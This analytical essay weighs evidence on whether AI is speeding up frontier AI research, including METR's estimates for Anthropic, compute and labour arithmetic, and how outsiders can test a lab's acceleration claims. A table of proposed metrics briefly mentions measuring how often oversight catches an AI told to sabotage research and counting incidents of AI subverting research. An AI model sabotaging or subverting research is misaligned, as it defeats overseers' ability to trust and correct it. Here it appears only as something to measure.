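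The range is wide because difficulty has no natural unit. Suppose three models released at one-year intervals solve the easiest 40, 60 and 90 of 100 tasks. If difficulty rises evenly from task to task, progress went from 20 units a year to 30, a 1.5-fold speed-up. But if the hardest tasks are about equally hard, the 30 tasks gained in the second year may span no more difficulty than the 20 gained in the first, in which case progress did not speed up.

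When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would be a reason to trust the pooled figure less.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement rests partly on evidence the public can't see, as Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

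Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

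### Did AI cause the speed-up?

A lab can improve its models faster by buying more chips, hiring more people or finding a better training method. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before.

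METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a possible explanation for Anthropic's recent speed-up that doesn't depend on coding agents. Industry progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nearly all of that increase came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025,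 when their rate of improvement rose by about the same factor. Each lab has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have done so later.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some support to the claim that models are improving faster. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

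As nostalgebraist reads the data, OpenAI's case also shows that a new training method can keep progress faster for a long time. A year of faster progress at Anthropic is therefore not enough to show that AI is doing the research. Support for METR's 80% has to come from other evidence, such as how much researchers' work has changed, and most of that evidence is secret.

A second possibility is that Anthropic's models made a single large jump. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, belongs to a new and larger model family. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone could fit a pattern in which progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic's newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend, because they kept improving quickly after the jump. Including them also raises the estimated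 speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. If that is right, the lasting speed-up is less than 1.9 times, and part of last year's progress came from a change in model size that Anthropic can't repeat every year.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes an internal index that has risen steadily by about 0.1 points a month. Argon scored above that trend. Google attributed the difference to more compute and organisational investment, and reported no significant speed-up from AI.

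The 0.1 points a month can't be used to judge whether Google is slower than Anthropic. AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, or 2.4 a month, but the two indexes use different units. Only changes in slope are comparable, and they take time to show. If DeepMind's progress had doubled in April, its index would have been 0.6 points above the old trend six months later. That would be hard to notice if models normally land half a point above or below the trend.

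Google has one model above the trend, Argon. Anthropic was in the same position in the spring, and its later models showed that its progress had sped up as well as jumped. Argon might be the first sign of the same change at Google, or it might just be the product of a bigger training run. Google's next few models should show which explanation is right.

The labs may really differ too. Autonomous agents produced 11.9% of DeepMind's pull requests, while Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August. The two shares have different denominators, but they suggest that Anthropic had handed over more of the work. Anthropic's models also improved relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which makes the later rise look larger. A lab without such a slow period would show a smaller speed-up even if it were now moving just as fast.

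At the end of November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His statement and the October report can both be true, although they seem to conflict.

AI may be keeping the rate of progress steady. Suppose each year's improvements take twice as much research work as the last year's, but hiring raises the amount of work a lab can do by only half. If AI does the missing quarter of the work needed, progress continues at its old rate, whereas without AI it would have slowed down.

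The News International's headline about the interview also refers to faster Gemini releases, but releasing models more often is different from improving them faster. A lab that halves both the time between models and the improvement in each is still improving at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu's statement included no measurement that would show whether Gemini is improving faster or only being released more often, so the October index remains the better evidence on DeepMind's pace.

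### Public records of better algorithms

If AI is good at finding better algorithms, public records should also show it. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* examined trends in three fields for changes in slope, using January 2026 as the likely turning point.

Security research sped up greatly. Researchers reported nine vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in all of 2025, and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count rose from six to 39 by early August. Mathematics seemed to have sped up somewhat, though progress there is harder to measure objectively.

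Algorithms showed no clear change. The note tracks seven records, including the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish, which has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. Only one change to Stockfish is credited to a language model, and it improved speed by 0.6%. The best known bound on the number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices has barely moved since 2010, and people proved every improvement.

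The data closest to a lab's work comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time on fixed hardware. Contestants have cut the time about 700-fold since 2019. Five of the improvements are credited to AI, and these account for a fairly small share of the total, though people may have used AI without saying so. Progress was slow from January to August 2025 and has been regular since September.

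This is puzzling to anyone who thinks AI has transformed algorithm research, because researchers have reported striking results on individual problems. Differences in spending may partly explain it. Anthropic alone committed up to $100 million in model credits to finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and nobody has spent a comparable sum on Stockfish. Labs may also keep their best algorithms secret. Anthropic deliberately limits how much the public Claude Fable 5 helps with frontier model development, so outsiders trying to speed up nanoGPT may have a weaker assistant than Anthropic's own researchers have.

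But that restriction can't explain the chess or matrix records. The public evidence is best read as a reason to doubt that AI speeds up every kind of optimisation equally, and it doesn't settle what happens inside labs. Models' relevant skills are certainly growing, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

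### What a doubling would require of researchers

Cotra works out how much faster AI must have made Anthropic's researchers if METR is right that the company's progress has doubled, and if AI is the reason.

Labs improve models in two ways: they train on more compute, and they find better software, meaning algorithms and methods that get more out of the same compute. Multiplying the two gives "effective compute", and growth rates of things that multiply add up. Set the old growth rate at 1 and let s be the share of it that came from compute. Software supplied the other 1 − s. If compute keeps growing as before and total progress doubles, software progress has to rise by a factor k such that:

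s + (1 − s)k = 2, so k = (2 − s) / (1 − s)

If compute supplied a third of the old growth, k is 2.5. If it supplied half, k is 3.

Researchers' labour is in turn only one ingredient of software progress, because they need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in a Cobb-Douglas function like the one Kwa uses for code and other work:

software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

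If experiment compute follows its previous trend, raising software progress by a factor of k takes k² times as much labour, so a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times requires a labour uplift of 6.25 to 9. Cotra widens the range to 4 to 9 because the doubling and AI's part in it are both uncertain. She then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Anthropic's staff gave an average of about 12 in informal emoji polls on Slack in October.

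The result depends heavily on the speed-up that goes in. The table leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

| Progress speed-up | Labour uplift if compute supplied a third | Labour uplift if compute supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 25 |

The required uplift varies more than tenfold between the first figure and the last, neither of which would have surprised METR. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the required uplift falls to between 4.8 and 6.8.

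The assumption about compute's share seems reasonably accurate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4–5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3–10. If compute grows by a factor of 4.5, its share is between 40% and 58%, slightly above Cotra's range, and the required uplift is between 7 and 11.

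Reversing the calculation gives an estimate of progress from uplift. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents in the second quarter was 2.5. Software progress would then rise by a factor of 1.58, the square root of 2.5, and total progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. That total is close to METR's estimate from all developers' models, and to the 1.15–1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. The fourfold gain in Anthropic's March poll would raise total progress by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

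A true doubling would mean either uplift rose sharply between spring and October or AI helps in ways that code-based estimates don't capture. Newer internal models make a sharp rise possible, but a speed-up of about 1.4x would fit the rest of the evidence on uplift better.

### Experiment compute

Cotra's squaring step assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute, but coding agents don't add chips. If each experiment needs 100 chips for a week, a lab with 10,000 chips for experiments can run 100 a week, whether an engineer takes a day or ten minutes to write each one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other training outside the final runs took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

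Agents also use chips themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share started very small, experiments lost little compute, but the share can't grow 100-fold again.

The next table shows the labour uplift needed to double total progress at different elasticities of substitution between labour and compute, still assuming that the two are equally important at the start.

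| Elasticity | Uplift if software progress must rise 2.5-fold | Uplift if it must rise 3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (labour replaces compute poorly) | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 6.25 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 4 | 5 |

The top row applies Amdahl's law again, assuming that half the work is experiments that can't be sped up. Unlimited labour could then at most double the rate of software progress, so a 2.5-fold increase would be impossible.

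Nobody knows whether more labour can make up for limited compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One implied that labour and compute are substitutes, and the other that adding one helps little without adding the other. Historical data may not be able to settle this, because the labs' staff and chips grew together.

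If AI really doubled Anthropic's progress while compute grew as before, either the top row is wrong or agents are getting more out of each chip. For example, if a fifth of experiments used to fail because of bugs and agents now catch those bugs first, the lab gets 1.25 times as many results from the same chips. Agents can also make experiment code faster. If that lets each chip do 1.5 times as much, the labour uplift required under Cotra's formula falls from 6.25–9 to 4.2–6.

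Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Just Showed Us AI Building Itself* reports that, in a test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made the code for one research task run 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher achieves about a fourfold speed-up in four to eight hours.

This is an impressive result on a task that suits AI well, because running the code immediately shows whether a change helped. It doesn't mean that a lab's experiments will run 52 times as fast. The chip limits how fast code can run, and labs have already optimised the code they run most. If a program already uses half of its chips' capacity, further optimisation can at most double its speed.

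Each piece of code also accounts for only part of a training run's time. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, made one important component of Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The component must have taken about 5% of the total time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

### Choosing what to try

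When compute is scarce, progress depends on how well researchers choose experiments. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, a researcher who raises that to one in five gets twice the progress from the same chips. Faster coding would not do as much for a lab whose chips are already busy. Research judgement, or "taste", therefore matters more as coding gets faster.

Anthropic tested this ability on 129 decisions about what a researcher should do next. *Recursive R&D Atlas*, a website that summarises the evidence on AI research automation, reports an April 2026 result of 64% in Claude's favour. If that covers all 129 decisions, Claude did better on about 83, and the margin of error runs from 56% to 72%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

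The significance of the 64% result depends on how the decisions were chosen and on how Claude performs on a control set. Suppose researchers choose well 80 times out of 100, and a test looks only at the 20 bad choices. Claude improves on 64% of those, or about 13. But if it would also have replaced a fifth of the 80 good choices with worse ones, following its advice would have made 16 decisions worse, leaving the lab slightly worse off overall. A control set of decisions that turned out well would reveal those errors.

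Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing the project. A researcher whose training run has just diverged has a few sensible options and will soon know whether the choice was right. Deciding whether to spend a year on a new architecture means weighing it against many other projects, and the researcher may never learn how the rejected ones would have turned out.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could give models the judgement for such decisions. But the company argues that models may not need that judgement, because breakthroughs like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between is incremental work that Claude already does well.

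Agents that handle all the routine work could make a lab several times faster even if people still made every important choice. But if people keep 5% of the work and agents do the rest instantly, research labour speeds up at most 20-fold unless people also learn to choose faster. For the gains to keep compounding, models would have to take over a growing share of the work people now keep.

### When would the gains compound?

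For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in the models has to speed up research by more than the next improvement gets harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition that labs could measure. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone keeps speeding up progress, with the number of researchers and chips held constant. It happens when a product of three factors exceeds 1:

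return on research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability

The return on research compares how fast software improves with how fast labs add people and compute. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of software on capability at 6.5, based on how compute relates to scores on Epoch AI's index. The product of these two numbers and the gain in research productivity per extra index point exceeds 1 only if that gain is at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% since coding agents arrived.

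Tripling the efficiency of software adds about seven points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, research becomes about 1.9 times as productive. But with a return of 1, the lab then needs three times as much research effort to keep improving its software at the same rate. If it added no people or chips, AI would soften the slowdown, but progress would still fall to about 0.6 times its earlier rate.

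In practice, labs add people and chips, so progress can speed up for a while even below the threshold. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. This loop is slower than the software one, but it is already operating.

The comparison of 9% with 15% depends on uncertain estimates. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the return on research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. The 9% is uncertain too. They expect it to rise, but recent self-reports from Anthropic don't support a higher figure. Staff estimates went from 4 in March to 12 in October, while AECI, at its recent pace, rose by about 17 points. That means the staff estimates grew by about 7% for each AECI point.

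In a separate note, two of the paper's authors call this calibration "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They consider the reasons an acceleration might not last, find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid one (METR, 2026).

A self-sustaining acceleration could also be temporary. AI may greatly improve some parts of training, such as code whose speed is easy to measure, and do little for others, such as the choice of architecture. Suppose each accounts for half of a training run's compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for the first part tenfold, the whole run needs 55% of the original compute. Another tenfold cut in the same part lowers the total only to 50.5%. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. It would look like the start of an explosion until the part AI had barely improved accounted for most of the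 compute.

Progress might also speed up only in the narrow skills that help with AI research. An index made up mostly of well-specified tasks could then rise quickly while models improved much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence that acceleration can continue, since METR looked at internal data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A bottleneck that will appear at four times the old pace may also be undetectable at twice the old pace.

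Cotra takes the possibility of compounding most seriously. If AI already lets researchers do in about a month what used to take a year, better models should speed them up further. Cotra says that if this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. The extrapolation starts from a speed-up of about 10x, so it is much weaker if Anthropic's true speed-up is closer to 1.4x than 2x.

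The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in late November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040, but put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about one in five. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, among others, for the finding that software progress historically could not sustain itself without further feedback from AI.

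## How can an outsider test a lab's claim of acceleration?

Investors, regulators and journalists can rarely inspect a lab's code or unreleased models, but they can test a claim of acceleration by asking for records that most large software organisations already keep. The first step is to check what the claimed figure counts, because correcting it for hiring doesn't help if it counts the wrong thing.

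| Step | Record to ask for | Commonest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify which rung of the ladder the lab is claiming | The exact wording, and the measure behind it | Taking a share of code as evidence of speed |
| 2. Fix the unit and the denominator | The script or query that produced the figure | Comparing figures that count different things |
| 3. Fix the baseline period before seeing the result | Monthly data for at least two years | Starting from an unusually low month |
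| 4. Ask what would have happened without AI | Priorities that staff set before the work began | Treating everything done with AI as a gain |
| 5. Correct for quality and rework | Reversals, incidents and repairs, linked to the original change | Counting a change and its repair as two deliveries |
| 6. Separate AI from other inputs | Headcount, compute and spending by month | Crediting AI with the effects of hiring or new chips |
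| 7. Look for the effect one rung up | Release logs for a claim about output, capability scores for a claim about delivery | Assuming that the gain carries through |
| 8. Check who measured it and what the lab withheld | The evaluator's terms of access and a list of redactions | Treating an outside name as full verification |

A claim's meaning can change as people repeat it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the company as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A reader could take that to mean that Anthropic releases models twice as often or that its engineers work twice as fast, but METR's estimate covers neither. The strongest claim, recursive self-improvement, is also ambiguous. In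 *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell it from routine AI development. A lab's use of the term can't settle that while companies use it in both a strict and a loose sense.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI lab announces, "Agents write 90% of our code and we ship five times faster." The 90% measures only who wrote the code, so it could be accurate without supporting the claim about delivery speed. An outsider should therefore set it aside and ask how the lab arrived at the fivefold figure.

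The lab says its engineers merged 400 pull requests a week in December 2025 and 2,000 a week in November 2026, so "faster" means more changes per week. The typical time from opening a task to releasing it fell only from ten days to eight, so a customer waiting for a particular fix gets it 1.25 times as fast. Engineers have also been splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The lab's issue tracker, which links each task to its pull requests, shows that 320 tasks a week reached production in December and 1,000 in November.

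December is a poor baseline because many engineers were on holiday. The outsider had asked in advance for the average of 2025, the last full year before the lab adopted agents. That average was 400 tasks a week.

Engineers had marked 200 of November's 1,000 tasks as jobs that nobody would have scheduled without agents. These tasks are worth something, though probably less than the rest, so counting them in full gives an upper estimate and leaving them out gives a lower one.

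In 2025, a tenth of completed tasks repaired or reversed an earlier change, and by November the share had risen to 16%. A repair only restores something the lab has already counted as delivered, so the outsider removes repairs from both totals.

The lab also has 25% more engineers than in 2025. Without AI, the new engineers would have raised output by 25% if they are as productive as their colleagues, or by 12.5% if they are half as productive. In January 2026, a month before it adopted the agents, the lab doubled its test machines, and deliveries rose to 10% above the 2025 average. One month is weak evidence, but the extra machines would presumably have kept helping. Together, these changes suggest that without AI the lab would now complete between 446 and 495 useful tasks a week, up from 360.

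| What the outsider compares | Before | November 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests, from December | 400 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| Tasks that reached production, from December | 320 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| The same, from the 2025 average | 400 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| With and without low-priority jobs | 400 | 800–1,000 | 2.0–2.5 |
| After removing repairs | 360 | 672–840 | 1.9–2.3 |
| Against the estimate for the lab without AI | 446–495 | 672–840 | 1.4–1.9 |

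The lab could defensibly claim to deliver about twice as many useful changes as in 2025, with a quarter more engineers. AI itself contributed a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. The uncertainty in both figures reflects only a few judgement calls, and ordinary week-to-week variation would add to it.

If a lab's delivery has really doubled, its models might also be improving faster. Suppose the lab's capability index is rising 1.1 times as fast as in 2025, which is within its normal variation. Delivery could still have doubled, because most of the extra changes may have gone into the lab's products rather than its research. But the index gives no reason to think that the models are improving twice as fast, let alone five times.

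The lab did all the counting itself and withheld its incident log. Its repair figures include only faults found so far, and there has been less time to find faults in November's changes than in those from 2025. The upper end of each range is therefore less trustworthy than the lower end.

### METR's review of a staff survey

METR has applied several of these checks to Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. The model had already passed most of the company's autonomy tests, so they could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

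METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* goes through the survey question by question. The most important question was whether, with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

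Five of the 16 respondents first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up only with people who gave high answers can correct mistakes in only one direction. If two of the five and two of the other eleven had misread the question, Anthropic would have found only the first two mistakes. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

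One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also thought the survey's framing might have led people to give low answers. Respondents read in the opening lines that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher safety level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Even a better survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had offered evidence against full automation, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously before it replaced researchers completely, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

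METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. Nobody can make the second check on models that only the lab's staff have used, and those models matter most to a claim about current acceleration.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, while the private version put it just below two. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but it would have fit a speed-up of 1.2 equally well. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

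The number matters in practice because it also appears in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes since the previous report. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause.

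At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it.

The disagreement depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, against an earlier average of about 15. If its fastest sustained rate in that earlier period had been 18 points a year, the speed-up under the policy would be 1.6 times rather than 1.9. Anthropic did have a relatively slow spell before late 2025, so the choice of baseline matters in practice.

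The baseline could also make the estimated speed-up too low. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, so AI may already have been helping its researchers for part of METR's baseline period, which would make the earlier rate too high.

The August wording also differs from the policy in what it compares. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The policy instead compares the present rate of progress with the past rate. On METR's rough figures for October, progress had doubled, but it would have reached 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI had made it about 1.67 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic could therefore meet the first condition of its policy and still truthfully deny that AI had doubled its speed.

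The condition about AI's role is easier to meet than the doubling, since it requires only a plausible link and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's estimates of the speedup range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on reasonable choices in the analysis, so the evidence places Anthropic near its threshold but doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. A threshold like this needs a rule for uncertain cases, such as treating it as crossed once an outside evaluator sees more than a one-in-four chance that it has been.

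### Which records would help most?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far labs have automated their research and the effects of that automation.

| Source of the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; the same tasks done by people, by AI and by both together; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance |
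| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-made work, by level of oversight; incidents in which AI subverts research |
| The organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; compute used for each activity; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

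The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance helps an outsider distinguish better software from bigger training runs. If a lab can match last year's score with half the compute, its software has become twice as efficient. Labs were already making large gains of this kind before coding agents existed, so to support a claim of acceleration, a lab also has to show that the gains are coming faster than before.

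A record of how researchers spend their time would show the share spent coding, which is needed to apply Amdahl's law. Labs should have started keeping one before agents arrived, but the tracking software raises privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues consider the defect figures the most laborious oversight measure to collect. The figures would still be valuable. If 2% of closely checked changes had defects and 6% of barely checked ones did, some of the lab's extra speed would be coming from skipped checks. The comparison would understate the effect of checking if people checked the riskiest changes most closely.

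Organisational figures such as compute spending and headcount are easier to obtain, but they are also easier to misread. Chan and colleagues suggest that a rising compute share of research spending could signal automation, though it could also mean that the lab bought more chips for training. For example, if a lab raises its compute budget from $4 billion to $8 billion and its staff budget from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, compute's share rises from 80% to 84%, whichever explanation is correct. Headcount can also mislead, because a fast-growing lab can automate a great deal of work while still hiring.

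Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, since none of them tracks automation perfectly. They also expect labs to publish strong benchmark results voluntarily and perhaps leave out weak ones. A lab can guard against this by committing to a list of measures and publication dates before it knows the results.

A primer from the UK's AISI covers what would help governments and the public keep track of automated AI research. AISI is concerned that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards. It also notes that as AI does more of the work, each generation of AI has more influence on the next.

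A single speed-up figure is not enough for either concern. If safety testing takes three months and models start improving twice as fast, the lab's newest internal model will be twice as far ahead of the tested one when testing ends. A government would also need to know how long testing takes, how much of the research AI leads, and who can stop it. Chan and colleagues propose surveys of high-stakes decisions and lists of permissions, which could provide some of this information.

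### Who gains from a high or low figure?

METR published its assessment about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. Salvaggio discusses the findings alongside the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking. Investors would presumably pay more for a company whose product speeds up its own development. Salvaggio also says that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors and that Anthropic commissioned the report. METR took no payment for it, but it depends on labs for access, and an evaluator that embarrasses a lab may worry about losing that access.

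Safety rules give labs an incentive to report low figures. In February, Anthropic accepted that it would have to write more comprehensive risk reports if it became less confident that its model couldn't automate research. Announcing a doubling might also attract regulators. But a company campaigning for regulation, as Anthropic is, has a reason to emphasise rapid progress.

An outsider can't easily predict from these motives whether a given figure will be too high or too low. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which makes "may imminently meet" more credible there than in a blog post. But lawyers also encourage companies to list every risk that might arise. It is also unclear what investors want. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced a delay to the company's next model and limits on using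 new models for research. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors reward only speed.

Outsiders can learn more by comparing what a company tells different audiences than by guessing at its motives. The August report is the clearest case, because METR read both the public and private versions and found the private one closer to the threshold. This is some evidence that the public version was an understatement, though Anthropic also thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

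### Secrecy and its costs

Anthropic has a serious argument for withholding evidence. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details have commercial value and might help rivals speed up. That risk matters to anyone who worries about a race between labs, since publishing methods for faster research could speed up all of them.

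The argument for secrecy is much stronger for methods than for totals. A description of how agents run a certain kind of training experiment could save a rival months of work. Rivals would learn far less from the number of experiments per researcher, although even a total can show them that an approach is worth copying.

Evaluators' rights have improved as their access has grown. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the February report. It had the same right over an October review of a different part of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It used neither veto and made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could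 and could not discuss. Anthropic redacted far more this time, but METR had also seen far more, whereas the October reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. A report by an evaluator with little access may contain nothing to redact, so an unredacted report can be less informative than a heavily redacted one.

Outsiders can check secret evidence without publishing it. A second evaluator could make its own estimate from the same records, which would show how much the estimate depends on METR's judgement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk report, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it had not done so for August's. In a later post, Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

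Chan and colleagues suggest that labs report sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals. Such totals protect confidentiality poorly when only a few labs report. If three labs report the share of their research that AI leads and the published average is 40%, a lab whose own figure is 20% can work out that its two rivals average 50%. Publishing a range, or waiting a year, would reveal less.

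### Could a waiting period serve as an experiment?

At the end of November, Anthropic announced a rule that might produce better evidence. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's commitment that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment, apparently meaning a policy trial. But if the company records what its teams do during those two weeks, it could also measure how much the new model helps them.

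As worded, the rule lets other teams use the new model immediately. Suppose product and safety teams complete 100 tasks in the two weeks before they get it and 115 in the two weeks after, while the capabilities teams, still using the old model, go from 100 to 103. The difference between the two increases, 12 tasks, is an estimate of what the new model adds, because anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday or a faster test system, should show up in both groups. If the capabilities teams then rise to about 115 when their wait ends, the estimate becomes much more convincing.

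Researchers who know that a better model is two weeks away may save suitable work for it. If the capabilities teams postpone ten tasks out of 100, they will complete 90 during the wait and 110 afterwards. This would look like a 22% gain even if the model made no difference. The task list from before the announcement would help an outsider detect the postponed work. Teams also share code, so a product engineer with the new model might fix a tool used by capabilities researchers who are still waiting for it, which would make the model's effect look smaller.

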